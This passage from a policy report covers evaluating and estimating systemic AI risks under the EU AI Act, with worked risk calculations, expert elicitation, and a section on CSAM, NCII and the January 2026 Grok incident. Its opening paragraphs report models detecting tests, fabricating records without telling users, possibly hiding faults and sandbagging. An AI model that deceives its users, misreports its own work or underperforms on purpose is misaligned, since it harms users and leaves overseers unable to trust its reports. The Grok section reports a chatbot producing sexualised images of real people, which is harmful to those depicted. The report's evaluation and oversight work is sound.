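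Assessors therefore can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. One option is to run the same test with different descriptions of its purpose and report the spread of results. OpenAI has also begun to track the gap between tests and real use directly. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with adversarial audits. According to Infobae, these audits use AI agents with a lot of computing power to search for failures, and they found models that had fabricated records without telling the user.

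Monitoring real use comes too late to inform the first release decision, although a company can monitor its own staff's use beforehand. Simulations based on real conversations are more realistic than invented tests, but OpenAI warns that models may still detect inconsistencies in them. For dangerous abilities, a provider can also train the model further on the task and test it again. A much higher score may mean that the model already had the ability but didn't show it, or that it learned something new, so the assessor needs to consider how much training it took.

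METR found the obvious faults of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported them. If a future model showed far fewer, METR might be more worried, since the model could have learned to hide them. METR thinks ordinary testing before release can't settle whether a model has fewer faults or is hiding them, because this requires deep access to the company's internal systems. So a clean result on a behaviour test is weaker evidence when the developer has trained the model against the faults the test detects.

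### What makes a low score informative

A high score on a test of dangerous ability is easier to interpret than a low one. If the model completes a sound task, it can do that task under those conditions, and a reviewer can read the transcript to check that it didn't cheat or copy the answer. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it may also come from a small budget, a refusal, a software fault or sandbagging.

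A model can fail a test without lacking the capability being tested. In AISI's second simulated network, the first version of Mythos Preview that the institute tested could not complete an attack on industrial control equipment. AISI pointed out that this did not necessarily show the model was weak at such attacks, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came before the industrial ones. The later version completed the whole attack.

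A provider that wants to rely on a low score has to rule out the other explanations. If it claims that its model cannot help the low-skilled group move through a hospital's network, it could first show that the tasks are possible by having human experts complete them with the same tools. It could then run a model known to have the skill, to confirm that the test detects it. The testers would also need to check the failed runs for refusals and faults, and confirm that further training on similar tasks raises the score only slightly. Finally, the upper end of the confidence interval, not just the score, should be below the limit the provider set in advance, with a safety margin.

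The score should also have stopped rising before the token budget ran out. On the 32-step attack, McFadyen and colleagues found that the scores of both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview had levelled off by 100 million tokens. Sonnet probably lacked the ability to get further, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. Sonnet's low, flat curve is much better evidence of inability than a low score at a single small budget, but it applies only to the tools and methods in that test.

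## From test results to an estimate of probability and severity

A risk estimate covers how often a certain harm will happen over a certain period and how bad it will be. Even a trustworthy test score isn't enough to produce one, because it describes only the model. Suppose a model completes half the attacks in a sound test of network hacking. To estimate the risk to hospitals, the provider also needs to know how many groups would attack one, how far they would get without the model, and how long hospitals take to recover. The provider can't get these figures by testing the model, and they may affect the estimate more than the score does.

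The Code requires the provider to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk on its list (Samwald and colleagues, Measure 3.4). The estimates can use numbers, words or both, and can be presented as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format. The provider needs more than one estimate per risk, because the Model Report must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full ability.

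### What each format hides

A qualitative score, such as the Code's examples "moderate" and "critical", is a single word that merges probability and severity. A reader can't tell whether a "moderate" risk is likely but minor or unlikely but disastrous. Two providers may also use the same word for risks that differ a hundredfold.

A risk matrix has probability along one side and severity along the other. The provider places each risk in a cell defined in words, such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or in numbers, such as a 1–10% chance per year and €10–100 million of damage. Numerical ranges make the cells clearer, but each cell still covers very different risks. The numerical cell above includes both a 1% annual chance of losing €10 million, which is an expected loss of €100,000 a year, and a 10% annual chance of losing €100 million, which is an expected loss of €10 million a year.

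A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. A 9% chance of losing €90 million (an expected €8.1 million) falls in a lower probability band than an 11% chance of losing €12 million (an expected €1.3 million), so the smaller risk looks worse. A provider can also make a risk look smaller by splitting it into separate scenarios. If a harm has a 15% chance of happening in a year, ten independent scenarios for it might each have a chance of about 1.6%, which would put all ten in the 1–10% band.

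*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries, in which assessors trace the routes to harm, estimate how likely and severe each one is, and record their evidence and assumptions. Murray and colleagues summarise the likelihood calculation as the product of three probabilities: that the model has a capability, that somebody misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. Because there is little historical data on advanced AI, Wisakanto and colleagues use bands that span orders of magnitude rather than exact figures. Such bands suit rough knowledge, provided that the assessor also reports the estimate behind each band and notes when it lies close to a boundary.

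A probability distribution preserves the most information but is easy to misread. In SaferAI's cyber study, the curves show how uncertain the estimators were about the average annual loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. An attack that costs €1 billion once a century averages €10 million a year, but a curve centred on €10 million does not show that a single year's loss could reach €1 billion. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a given amount, and that rare, very costly attacks need separate modelling.

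### The basic calculation

For deliberate misuse, the calculation is a simple multiplication:

Expected harmful events a year = actors × share who attempt × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ to pₙ are the chances of completing each step, given that the attackers have completed the earlier ones. Multiplying the result by the average damage per event gives the expected annual loss. SaferAI uses the same structure but estimates the number of attempts per actor, since one group may attack many times.

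The low-skilled group attacking a hospital must complete four steps: prepare the attack, get into the network, reach the systems that care depends on, and disrupt them. In this example, which uses invented figures, there are 1,000 such groups and 2% of them attempt an attack in a given year, which makes 20 attempts. Without AI, the four steps have success rates of 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so an attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.015. The expected number of successful attacks is therefore 20 × 0.015 = 0.30 a year, or about three every ten years.

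Now suppose a model helps with the two middle steps. For illustration, the table uses the uplift from the biology trial with beginners, where the pooled estimate was 1.4 with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. It also uses an assumed damage of €10 million per attack.

| Uplift on each middle step | Success at step 2 | Success at step 3 | Attacks a year | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
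| None | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | €3.0 million |
| 0.74 (low end) | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.16 | €1.6 million |
| 1.4 (central estimate) | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.59 | €5.9 million |
| 2.62 (high end) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 2.06 | €20.6 million |

On the central estimate, the model roughly doubles the number of attacks. But the evidence is also compatible with about half as many attacks as before, or with almost seven times as many. A provider that reported only the central estimate of 0.59 attacks a year would leave out the most important finding, which is how little it knows about its model's effect. A trial four times as large, with about 600 people, would narrow the range to roughly 0.31 to 1.1 attacks a year if the central estimate stayed the same.

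Part of the spread comes from assuming the same uplift on both steps, so that any error in it counts twice. The high end of the interval is 3.5 times the low end for one step, but 12.5 times for two. If the factor of 2.62 applied to only one step, the result would be 0.79 attacks a year instead of 2.06. Equal uplift is convenient to assume but unlikely. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes uplift in biology as varying by stage, large for supplying information but low and uncertain for carrying out the whole process.

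The example also assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that a group that succeeds at one step is no more or less likely to succeed at the next. Suppose instead that half the groups are fairly good, with success rates of 0.35 and 0.5 on the middle steps, and the other half are poor, with rates of 0.05 and 0.1. The average success rates are still 0.2 and 0.3, but the average chance of completing both steps rises from 0.06 to 0.09, because the groups that get through step 2 are mostly the good ones. The expected number of attacks without AI is then 0.45 a year, 50% more than before. A provider that measured each step separately and multiplied the averages would miss this increase.

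The number of attempts may change too. If a model made hospital attacks look easier, and 4% of the groups tried one instead of 2%, the yearly attacks and losses in the three rows with AI would double. A laboratory trial can't detect this effect, because its organisers recruit the participants. Murray and colleagues accept that a higher chance of success would probably attract more attackers, but their method doesn't account for this.

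Safeguards need a separate factor in the estimate. SaferAI left this factor out of its cyber study but suggests adding it as the probability that an attacker gets full access to the model's abilities. If safeguards kept 80% of the groups from getting any help from the model, those groups would succeed as often as they did without AI. The central estimate would then be 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.29, or about 0.36 attacks a year, compared with 0.59 without safeguards. A provider could report both figures to make the comparison that the Model Report requires.

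*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) also shows that the same risk can look large or small depending on what counts as the event. In its example, a single attempt without AI has a 1.5% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of the year's 20 attempts succeeds is about 26%. For a model with hundreds of millions of conversations a day, the probability of harm per conversation will nearly always look reassuringly low.

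### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Ideally, a provider would test every step in nearly real conditions or take its figures from past incidents. Touzet and colleagues consider such tests intractable and note that historical data are lacking, so experts have to supply many of the numbers. Structured expert elicitation is designed to limit common errors in their judgements, such as overconfidence.

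SaferAI follows a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first works alone and gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. The experts then discuss their reasons and revise their answers separately. The organisers combine the final answers mathematically and do not press anyone to agree.

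Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried a shorter version in a two-hour workshop. They asked experts to estimate how likely a criminal group would be to develop and deploy malware (harmful software) with an AI model's help, given the hardest task the model could solve in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The experts started from a 25% chance of success without AI. Of the 20 people invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

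The combined estimate rose to 30–35% for the models of the time and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. The experts worked in two groups that disagreed sharply, which these ranges don't show. After discussing the fourth of the five tasks, three members of one group gave 55%, 60% and 60%, and two members of the other gave 33%. The first group believed that criminals with limited skills would gain a lot from such a model, while the second thought isolated exercises were a poor guide to the messy work of making real malware.

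The expert who ended on 55% had answered 40% before that discussion. Talking may therefore have made the estimates within each group more alike without making them more accurate. Testing the model on more hacking exercises wouldn't resolve the disagreement either, because the groups disagreed about what such exercises show. A trial in which people attempt the step itself, with and without AI, would be more useful.

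For their later cyber study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine took part. The experts assessed only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company. It had ten factors, each to be estimated at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to provide 50 sets of estimates. SaferAI reports that one scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

The nine experts differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than over probabilities. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the value without it, apparently because the expert had ignored that starting figure. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as one might expect of people who know their colleagues disagree with them. Some did so consistently and others hardly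 at all, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.8. Differences in the width of experts' ranges may therefore reflect their temperaments more than the evidence.

### Combining the answers

The researchers entered the estimates into a Bayesian network in which the model's benchmark result affects each factor, and each step depends on success in the previous one. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also proposes using Bayesian networks to combine data with expert judgement, although a realistic network needs many variables.

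SaferAI then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each run picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's range, and calculates the annual loss. The results form a distribution of annual losses. Using one expert per run keeps a pessimist's high estimates together, so an optimist's low ones don't offset them.

The width of the range depends heavily on whether the simulation draws factors together or independently. If it drew the two uplift factors in the hospital example independently, about 95% of the results would lie between 0.24 and 1.4 attacks a year. This range is narrower than the one in the table because two extreme values rarely come up in the same run. But if the model's general hacking skill determines the uplift on both steps, the wider range is correct.

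Because human experts were scarce, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary specialists and supply the estimates for the other eight scenarios. They compared its answers with the experts' answers for the small-company attack. Its probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. The method multiplies the factors, so these differences compound, and the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's.

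In seven of the nine scenarios, the calculation showed that the AI of the time increased the risk. It showed a decrease in the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states. The language model's written rationale was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but part of the decrease came from the ranges it gave for uncertain quantities. For quantities, SaferAI uses a distribution with a mean of (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6, where m is the most likely value and a and b are the ends of the range. If the most likely number of attackers is 20 and the range is 10–90, the mean is 30. Narrowing the range to 15–25 lowers the mean to 20, with the same most likely value. The language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original data, so the estimated risk could fall by a third without any evidence that attackers had become less dangerous.

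### Are the numbers worth having?

One common objection to these estimates is that they look more precise than they are. People will remember 0.59 attacks a year and forget the range of 0.16 to 2.06. Another objection is that many of the figures have no base rate, meaning a record of how often similar events happened in the past. For biological attacks, the record at least sets an upper limit. If a certain kind of attack had not occurred in 20 years, the rule of three would put its rate below about 0.15 a year, with 95% confidence. But this limit holds for next year only if conditions are similar to those of the previous 20 years, and a new model may change them.

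*Dark Speculation* (2025) raises the deeper objection that people may be unable even to imagine some outcomes of frontier AI, let alone assign probabilities to them. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) gives the example of banks' risk models before 2008, which omitted the possibility that mortgages in different regions would fail together, so they gave no probability range for it at all. Similarly, a provider cannot account for a scenario that nobody has written down by widening its intervals.

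Asking more experts may not help much if they all make the same mistake. If nine experts' errors are equally large and each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, their average is only about as accurate as that of 1.8 independent experts. Adding more experts with the same correlation could never raise that figure above two. The split in the malware workshop suggests that correlation is a real problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also calls the limits of expert elicitation in this field underexplored.

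These are strong reasons not to trust the numbers too much, but weaker reasons to leave them out. A provider that calls the risk to hospitals "moderate" has also made assumptions about how many groups will attack and how much its model will help them, but readers can't see those assumptions. Missing scenarios and shared mistakes affect a verbal rating as much as they affect a calculation.

Murray and colleagues add that people can notice when a numerical estimate is wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, somebody has to revise the model, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is consistent with almost any outcome. Numbers also make it possible to check the reviewers. SaferAI secretly falsified three of 12 probabilities, along with their justifications, before giving all 12 to a cybersecurity expert to review, and the expert objected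 to all three. SaferAI tested only one person, but other assessors could easily repeat the test.

The objection about false precision is still partly right, because a number seems more authoritative than a word. Reporting a range helps. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) explains such ranges with coin tosses. An assessor who puts a probability between 25% and 50% considers the event at least as likely as two heads in a row and at most as likely as heads on a single toss. The paper also recommends reporting how strong the knowledge behind an estimate is. In the hospital example, the provider would say that the 2% share of groups is a guess and that the uplift comes from a trial in a different field.

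The provider must also decide which part of the range to act on. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* notes that using the upper end errs on the side of caution, while using the lower end avoids unnecessary regulation. That choice depends on values, so the provider should make it in the Framework, before anyone knows the results. If there is no basis for even a rough range, as with some loss-of-control scenarios, the provider should say so instead of inventing a figure. It then needs some other reason to consider the risk acceptable.

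### Adding up the risks

Measure 4.1 of the Code requires the provider to determine whether each separate risk and the "overall systemic risk" are acceptable. Samwald and colleagues give no method for combining the separate risks into an overall estimate.

If all harms could be measured in the same unit, the provider could add up the expected losses. This sum would be correct even if the harms shared causes, as long as each estimate was correct and the provider did not count any damage twice. Shared causes do, however, affect the chance of a disaster. If ten independent risks each have a 1% chance of causing one in a given year, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. Each risk would be below a limit of 2%, but their combined chance would be almost five times that limit. If a single cause, such as the theft of the model, lay behind all ten, the chance of any disaster could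 be as low as 1%, but all ten would then happen at once. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but a government would have to prepare very differently for each.

Simply adding up harms also understates the total when one harm makes another worse. If a cyberattack closed hospitals during an epidemic, the two together would kill more people than they would separately. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods from the insurance industry can miss risks from such interactions, and Jackson and colleagues find that current risk models can't handle the number of variables involved.

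Different kinds of harm often have no common unit either. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers recruited 272 experts, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. For each risk, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show their uncertainty. The levels covered ten areas of harm, including physical injury, privacy and democratic norms. The researchers ask how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression. Using a shared scale still requires an answer, because whoever describes "severe" for each area decides which harms count as equal.

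Even risks of the same type can be hard to add. Murray and colleagues often had to narrow their scenarios to make the estimates more accurate, so adding up all nine scenarios would not give the total cyber risk. Some scenarios also overlap. In one, criminals steal and sell passwords, and the damage includes ransomware attacks by the buyers, some of which may also fall under the ransomware scenarios.

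Wisakanto and colleagues provide a tool that combines the estimates for all assessed risks in a report card. This is a useful overview, but readers of a single total could miss a rise in one risk if another fell. A provider would do better to list the expected deaths, lost days of hospital care and financial damage separately. It could then look for causes that several risks share, such as a way around the model's safeguards, and estimate the combined harm if each one occurred.

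## Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery: the harm and its legal status

People already use AI to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) in large quantities, so providers have more past cases to draw on when estimating these risks than they do for a risk such as loss of control, where there are few. But the available counts measure different things, and it isn't clear that either harm meets the Act's definition of a systemic risk.

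Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual material that depicts children. People can use AI to make it from an ordinary photograph of a real child, or without using any particular child's picture. In the recitals to Regulation 2026/1744, the European Union treats even wholly synthetic material as a grave threat because it can normalise and amplify sexual violence against children. Synthetic material may also waste investigators' time, since police who can't tell it from a real picture may search for a child who does not exist.

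NCII shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent. The same recitals call it sexual violence, mainly against women, and mention lasting psychological harm and the loss of dignity, privacy and control over one's life.

A child cannot consent, so a provider can refuse every request for sexual images of children, although it still has to judge whether the person in a picture is a child. For adults, whether an image is lawful can depend on consent. A woman and her former partner may each upload the same photograph of her and ask a model for a nude version, and nothing in the picture shows whether she agreed.

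A provider could block all realistic nude images of identifiable people, but this would also block some lawful uses. It could also ask for proof of consent. Seck and Maier (2026) warn in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* that such checks threaten privacy, especially that of sex workers.

### How people obtain these images

When people use a hosted product such as a chatbot, the provider can correct a weakness for everyone at once. But some people download an openly available model and remove its safeguards, and the original developer can't take those copies back.

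People can also use a "nudify" service, which turns ordinary photographs into nude images. Its operator has no interest in preventing the harm, because the service exists to produce these images. These routes overlap, since a nudify service may run on a model that someone else made freely available.

Other websites help people find such services. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) found 22 members of the European Parliament on "gateway" pages, which place a link to a nudify tool next to a politician's biography, portrait or social media accounts. In 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove CSAM online, found AI-made abuse material on AI companion sites and in advertisements on mainstream social media, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

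### What the counts include

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) identified 8,029 AI-made images and videos of realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024 (IWF, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). The total rose modestly, but there was a large shift from still images to video. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 (The Star, *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025*, 2026) to 3,443 in 2025 (YJLC, *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material*, 2026). If the IWF counted the same way in both years, still images fell from about 7,030 to about 4,590. Almost two thirds of the 2025 videos were in the most extreme category under UK law.

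The number of reports containing such material rose faster, from 193 to 491. One report can contain a single picture or hundreds, so neither count can be used to measure growth in the other. The IWF confirmed 312,030 reports of child abuse images of all kinds in 2025, so fewer than 0.2% contained material it classed as AI-made.

That share is probably too low. Desmarais (2026), in *Infinite violations AI fuels surge in extreme child abuse imagery report finds*, says that the count of AI material comes from users' reports and that investigators increasingly struggle to distinguish synthetic images from real ones. The count therefore misses unreported images, including those that never leave their maker's computer. Analysts may also classify very realistic AI images as photographs, which would lower the official count of AI images as the technology improves.

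The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, which helps people stop viewing abuse images, saw the number of people using AI to view or make such images double in a year, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025*. A charity like this learns mostly about people who seek help, so the figure is a sign of growth but does not measure how many offenders there are.

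Nobody has a comparable running count for NCII. Shultz and colleagues searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures and similar material. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament.

Only eight of the members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. The other results included gateway pages, forum requests, and search entries that might lead to deleted content or to nothing. The headline figure therefore overstates how many members had such images online at the time of the search. But a search by name can't find unlabelled images, and it provides little information about schoolgirls or colleagues whose pictures circulate in private messages.

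### Grok in January 2026

Grok, xAI's chatbot, is built into Elon Musk's social network X. On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter photographs of real people, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users needed to give only short instructions, and SpaceDaily gives "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes" as examples.

The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports that the surge in sexualised images began on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Users then had the chatbot undress women and children in real photographs. X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January (The Decoder gives 8 January), but this did not stop subscribers from misusing it. On 14 January, X added technical limits on undressing people.

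The best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok generated comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok generated between 29 December and 9 January. CCDH classed 12,995 of them as sexualised with the help of AI, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. This is 65% of the sample, which implies a total of about 3 million. CCDH also estimated that 23,000 sexualised images appeared to show children.

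The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women. CCDH also counted men and children, which may explain part of the difference.

Sampling error adds little uncertainty to the larger figure. With a sample of 20,000, the margin of error around 65% is about 0.7 percentage points, or some 30,000 images. The estimate for children is less precise because it corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample, so a 95% interval would run from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

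CCDH's definitions matter far more. It counted realistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised and could not establish whether the person had agreed, so the three million figure is not a count of NCII in the legal sense. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, calls the 23,000 images CSAM, but CCDH found only that they were sexualised and appeared to show children, and some may fall outside the legal definition. On the other hand, the estimate covers less than two weeks and only images on X, so it leaves out pictures that users made with Grok elsewhere.

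Problems continued after January. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images when users explicitly said that the people shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*. This second finding is especially damaging because a model usually has no information about consent, but here the users had supplied it.

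The European Commission opened an investigation of X in late January under the Digital Services Act (DSA). According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), the Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform. It is also examining whether, before launching them, X submitted the special risk assessment that the DSA requires for functions with a critical effect on a platform's risks.

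Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X had to include it. If she is right, the assessment failed before X estimated any probabilities, because it left out the product that created the risk. Citing internal documents, she also reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

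The Commission's case was still open in early December 2026. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* lists only one DSA fine against X, of €120 million. The Commission imposed it in December 2025, before the new feature existed, for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and restricting researchers' access to data. The Commission tells critics who find it too slow that its decisions have to hold up in court.

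The British regulator Ofcom has also been investigating X since January. In October it said it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had met its duties, including the duty to assess the risk of illegal content.

### Are these systemic risks?

The Code names CSAM and NCII only as examples to consider, so a provider can leave either off its list if it doesn't find the risk systemic. As a signatory, xAI had committed to considering both, but it could still have left them off.

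Two of the Act's three conditions are fairly easy to meet. The risk can spread across the value chain, because a model able to make such images can do so in every product that gives users that ability. It can also have a significant impact, since harm to fundamental rights counts. The Grok estimates leave little doubt that the scale is large, even if only a small part of the three million images met a legal definition.

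The harm also has some of the Code's contributing characteristics. CCDH estimates that Grok produced about 190 sexualised images a minute. X took more than a week to impose its first restriction. The harm is hard to reverse. Shultz and colleagues found that search engines still listed pages naming 26 members of the European Parliament after the websites hosting them had disappeared.

The remaining condition, that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, is much harder to meet. A small image model can turn a photograph of a person into a fake nude, and nudify services do little more than this. The IWF has monitored AI-made abuse imagery since early 2023, and the thousands of images it found in 2024 are hard to attribute to abilities that only today's leading models have. The jump in AI-made videos is better evidence that newer technology matters, but it doesn't show that frontier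 general-purpose models produced them, because specialised video models may account for most of them.

A provider could instead describe the risk as coming more from letting anyone who can type a sentence make a nude image of any person, inside a product that millions already use, than from the ability to make such images at all. X had 112 million monthly users in the EU when the Commission designated it as a very large platform in 2023. Recital 110 supports this reading to some extent because it mentions reach. But the description relies heavily on distribution, since a mediocre image editor built into X might have done much the same damage.

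The Act's wording therefore somewhat favours the case against classifying still images as a systemic risk. The case for inclusion is better when a model's general abilities clearly add something, such as realistic video or a conversation in which the model helps an inexperienced user improve the result. The Code names these harms as examples, so its drafters presumably thought that some models could qualify.

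If a provider adopts the narrow reading, it can drop both harms after a brief analysis. It then doesn't have to write scenarios, test the model for these harms, set a limit in advance or give the AI Office an estimate. Seck and Maier object to letting the provider make this choice about its own model. Grok illustrates the problem, since outsiders could measure the harm only after it had happened.

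Under the wide reading, the provider must do all of this before release, including tests that are themselves legally difficult. But the duty applies only to models with systemic risk. The maker of a small image model, or the operator of a nudify service that uses one, would have no duty under the Code on either reading, so classification alone can't deal with much of the harm.

### The EU ban

Kroet reports that before 2026, EU law dealt with deepfakes mostly through rules on privacy and transparency. The Commission initially doubted that a ban was necessary. According to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen considered existing laws, above all the DSA, sufficient to ensure a degree of compliance. However, the DSA doesn't cover nudify apps that aren't part of an online platform or search engine. Parliament and the member states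 agreed on the text of a ban in May, and it has applied since 2 December 2026.

Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the wording of the EU prohibition. A company may not put an AI system on the EU market if its purpose is to make CSAM or NCII. It also may not supply a system made for other purposes, such as an ordinary chatbot or image editor, if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

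The ban also covers people who use a system to make such material, but only if they are "deployers", which the Act defines to exclude personal, non-professional use. A teenager who turns a classmate's photograph into a nude image at home therefore appears to fall under criminal law rather than this ban. From 2027, an EU directive will require every member state to criminalise making such images and then sharing them with the public. As Seck and Maier quote it, that offence would not cover someone who makes an image of an adult and keeps it private.

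For NCII, the ban covers only realistic depictions of an identifiable person. It excludes cartoons, medical images made with consent, and pictures that reveal no intimate parts. Many of the Grok images showed women in bikinis, which Seck and Maier point out would not necessarily be illegal under the ban. Grok's bikini feature could cause much of the same humiliation without breaking this rule. For child sexual abuse material, the ban uses the definition in an existing EU directive and makes an exception where national law provides a defence, for example for certain safety tests.

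A provider's duty under this ban differs considerably from its duty to assess systemic risk.

| Question | Duty to assess systemic risk | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| What does it apply to? | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Any AI system on the EU market, however small |
| When do CSAM and NCII count? | When the provider finds the risk systemic | Always |
| What must the provider do? | Estimate the risk and reduce it to an acceptable level | Keep the system off the market unless the material is neither its purpose nor a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards |
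| Who sets the standard? | The provider, under the AI Office's supervision | The law, as the authorities and courts interpret it |

A provider can't defend a nudify app by arguing that its benefits outweigh its harms. Fines for breaching the EU ban can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court. On the ban's first day, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudify apps on their services.

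For ordinary products, though, the ban still requires much of the assessment. The recitals describe safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material, including when users try to get around them. To demonstrate this, a provider needs tests and some idea of an acceptable failure rate. If one image in 10,000 were illegal, the volume that CCDH reported for Grok would include about 460 illegal images in less than two weeks. Neither the ban nor its recitals specify whether that rate would be low enough. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

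Downloadable models remain the most difficult case. The ban covers outcomes that users can produce "without requiring significant technical modification". A developer whose model makes illegal images as soon as it is downloaded clearly risks breaching the ban. If users first have to retrain the model, the developer has a better defence, and responsibility moves to whoever supplies the altered version. Under the recitals, developers should also correct misuse that comes to light, as far as is reasonable given how they released the system, but a corrected version does not change copies people already have.

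### The United States and the United Kingdom

American and British law puts more weight on removing images quickly than EU law does. Shultz and colleagues report that new rules in both countries require platforms to take down AI-made NCII within 48 hours, while the DSA, EU data protection law and the new EU ban set no fixed deadline. The American deadline comes from the Take It Down Act of 2025, which also makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images. A removal deadline helps a victim who has found a picture of herself, but it does less to prevent the picture from being made. At the rate estimated for Grok, users could make more than 500,000 sexualised images in 48 hours.

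The British government also said in January 2026 that possessing, supplying or modifying an AI model made to produce CSAM would soon be a crime. Such an offence would apply even to someone who keeps an altered model on their own computer and never offers it to anyone. That person would fall outside the EU ban on supplying AI systems and is probably not a deployer either.

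## Testing for illegal imagery without producing it

A provider has to prevent its model from producing child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but may be unable to measure directly whether the model can produce it. To find out whether a model can break into a computer network, testers give it a practice network to attack. The equivalent test for CSAM would be to ask the model for such images and count how many it makes, but in most countries producing each one would be a crime. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt also point out, in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, that these images do harm as soon as they exist, whereas other synthetic content does harm only when somebody shares it.

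### Who may run the direct test

*Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out who may do what with CSAM, mainly from an American perspective. Three of its eight authors work at Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse.

| Group | May hold CSAM | May train a model on it | May generate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No |
| AI developers | Only in limited cases | Only in limited cases | No |
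| Reporting hotlines | Yes | Yes | No |
| Police | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hotlines such as the Internet Watch Foundation can check a filter against real material, but they can't test whether a model generates more of it. Police can run that test, though Kale and colleagues note that they may lack the money or technical skill.

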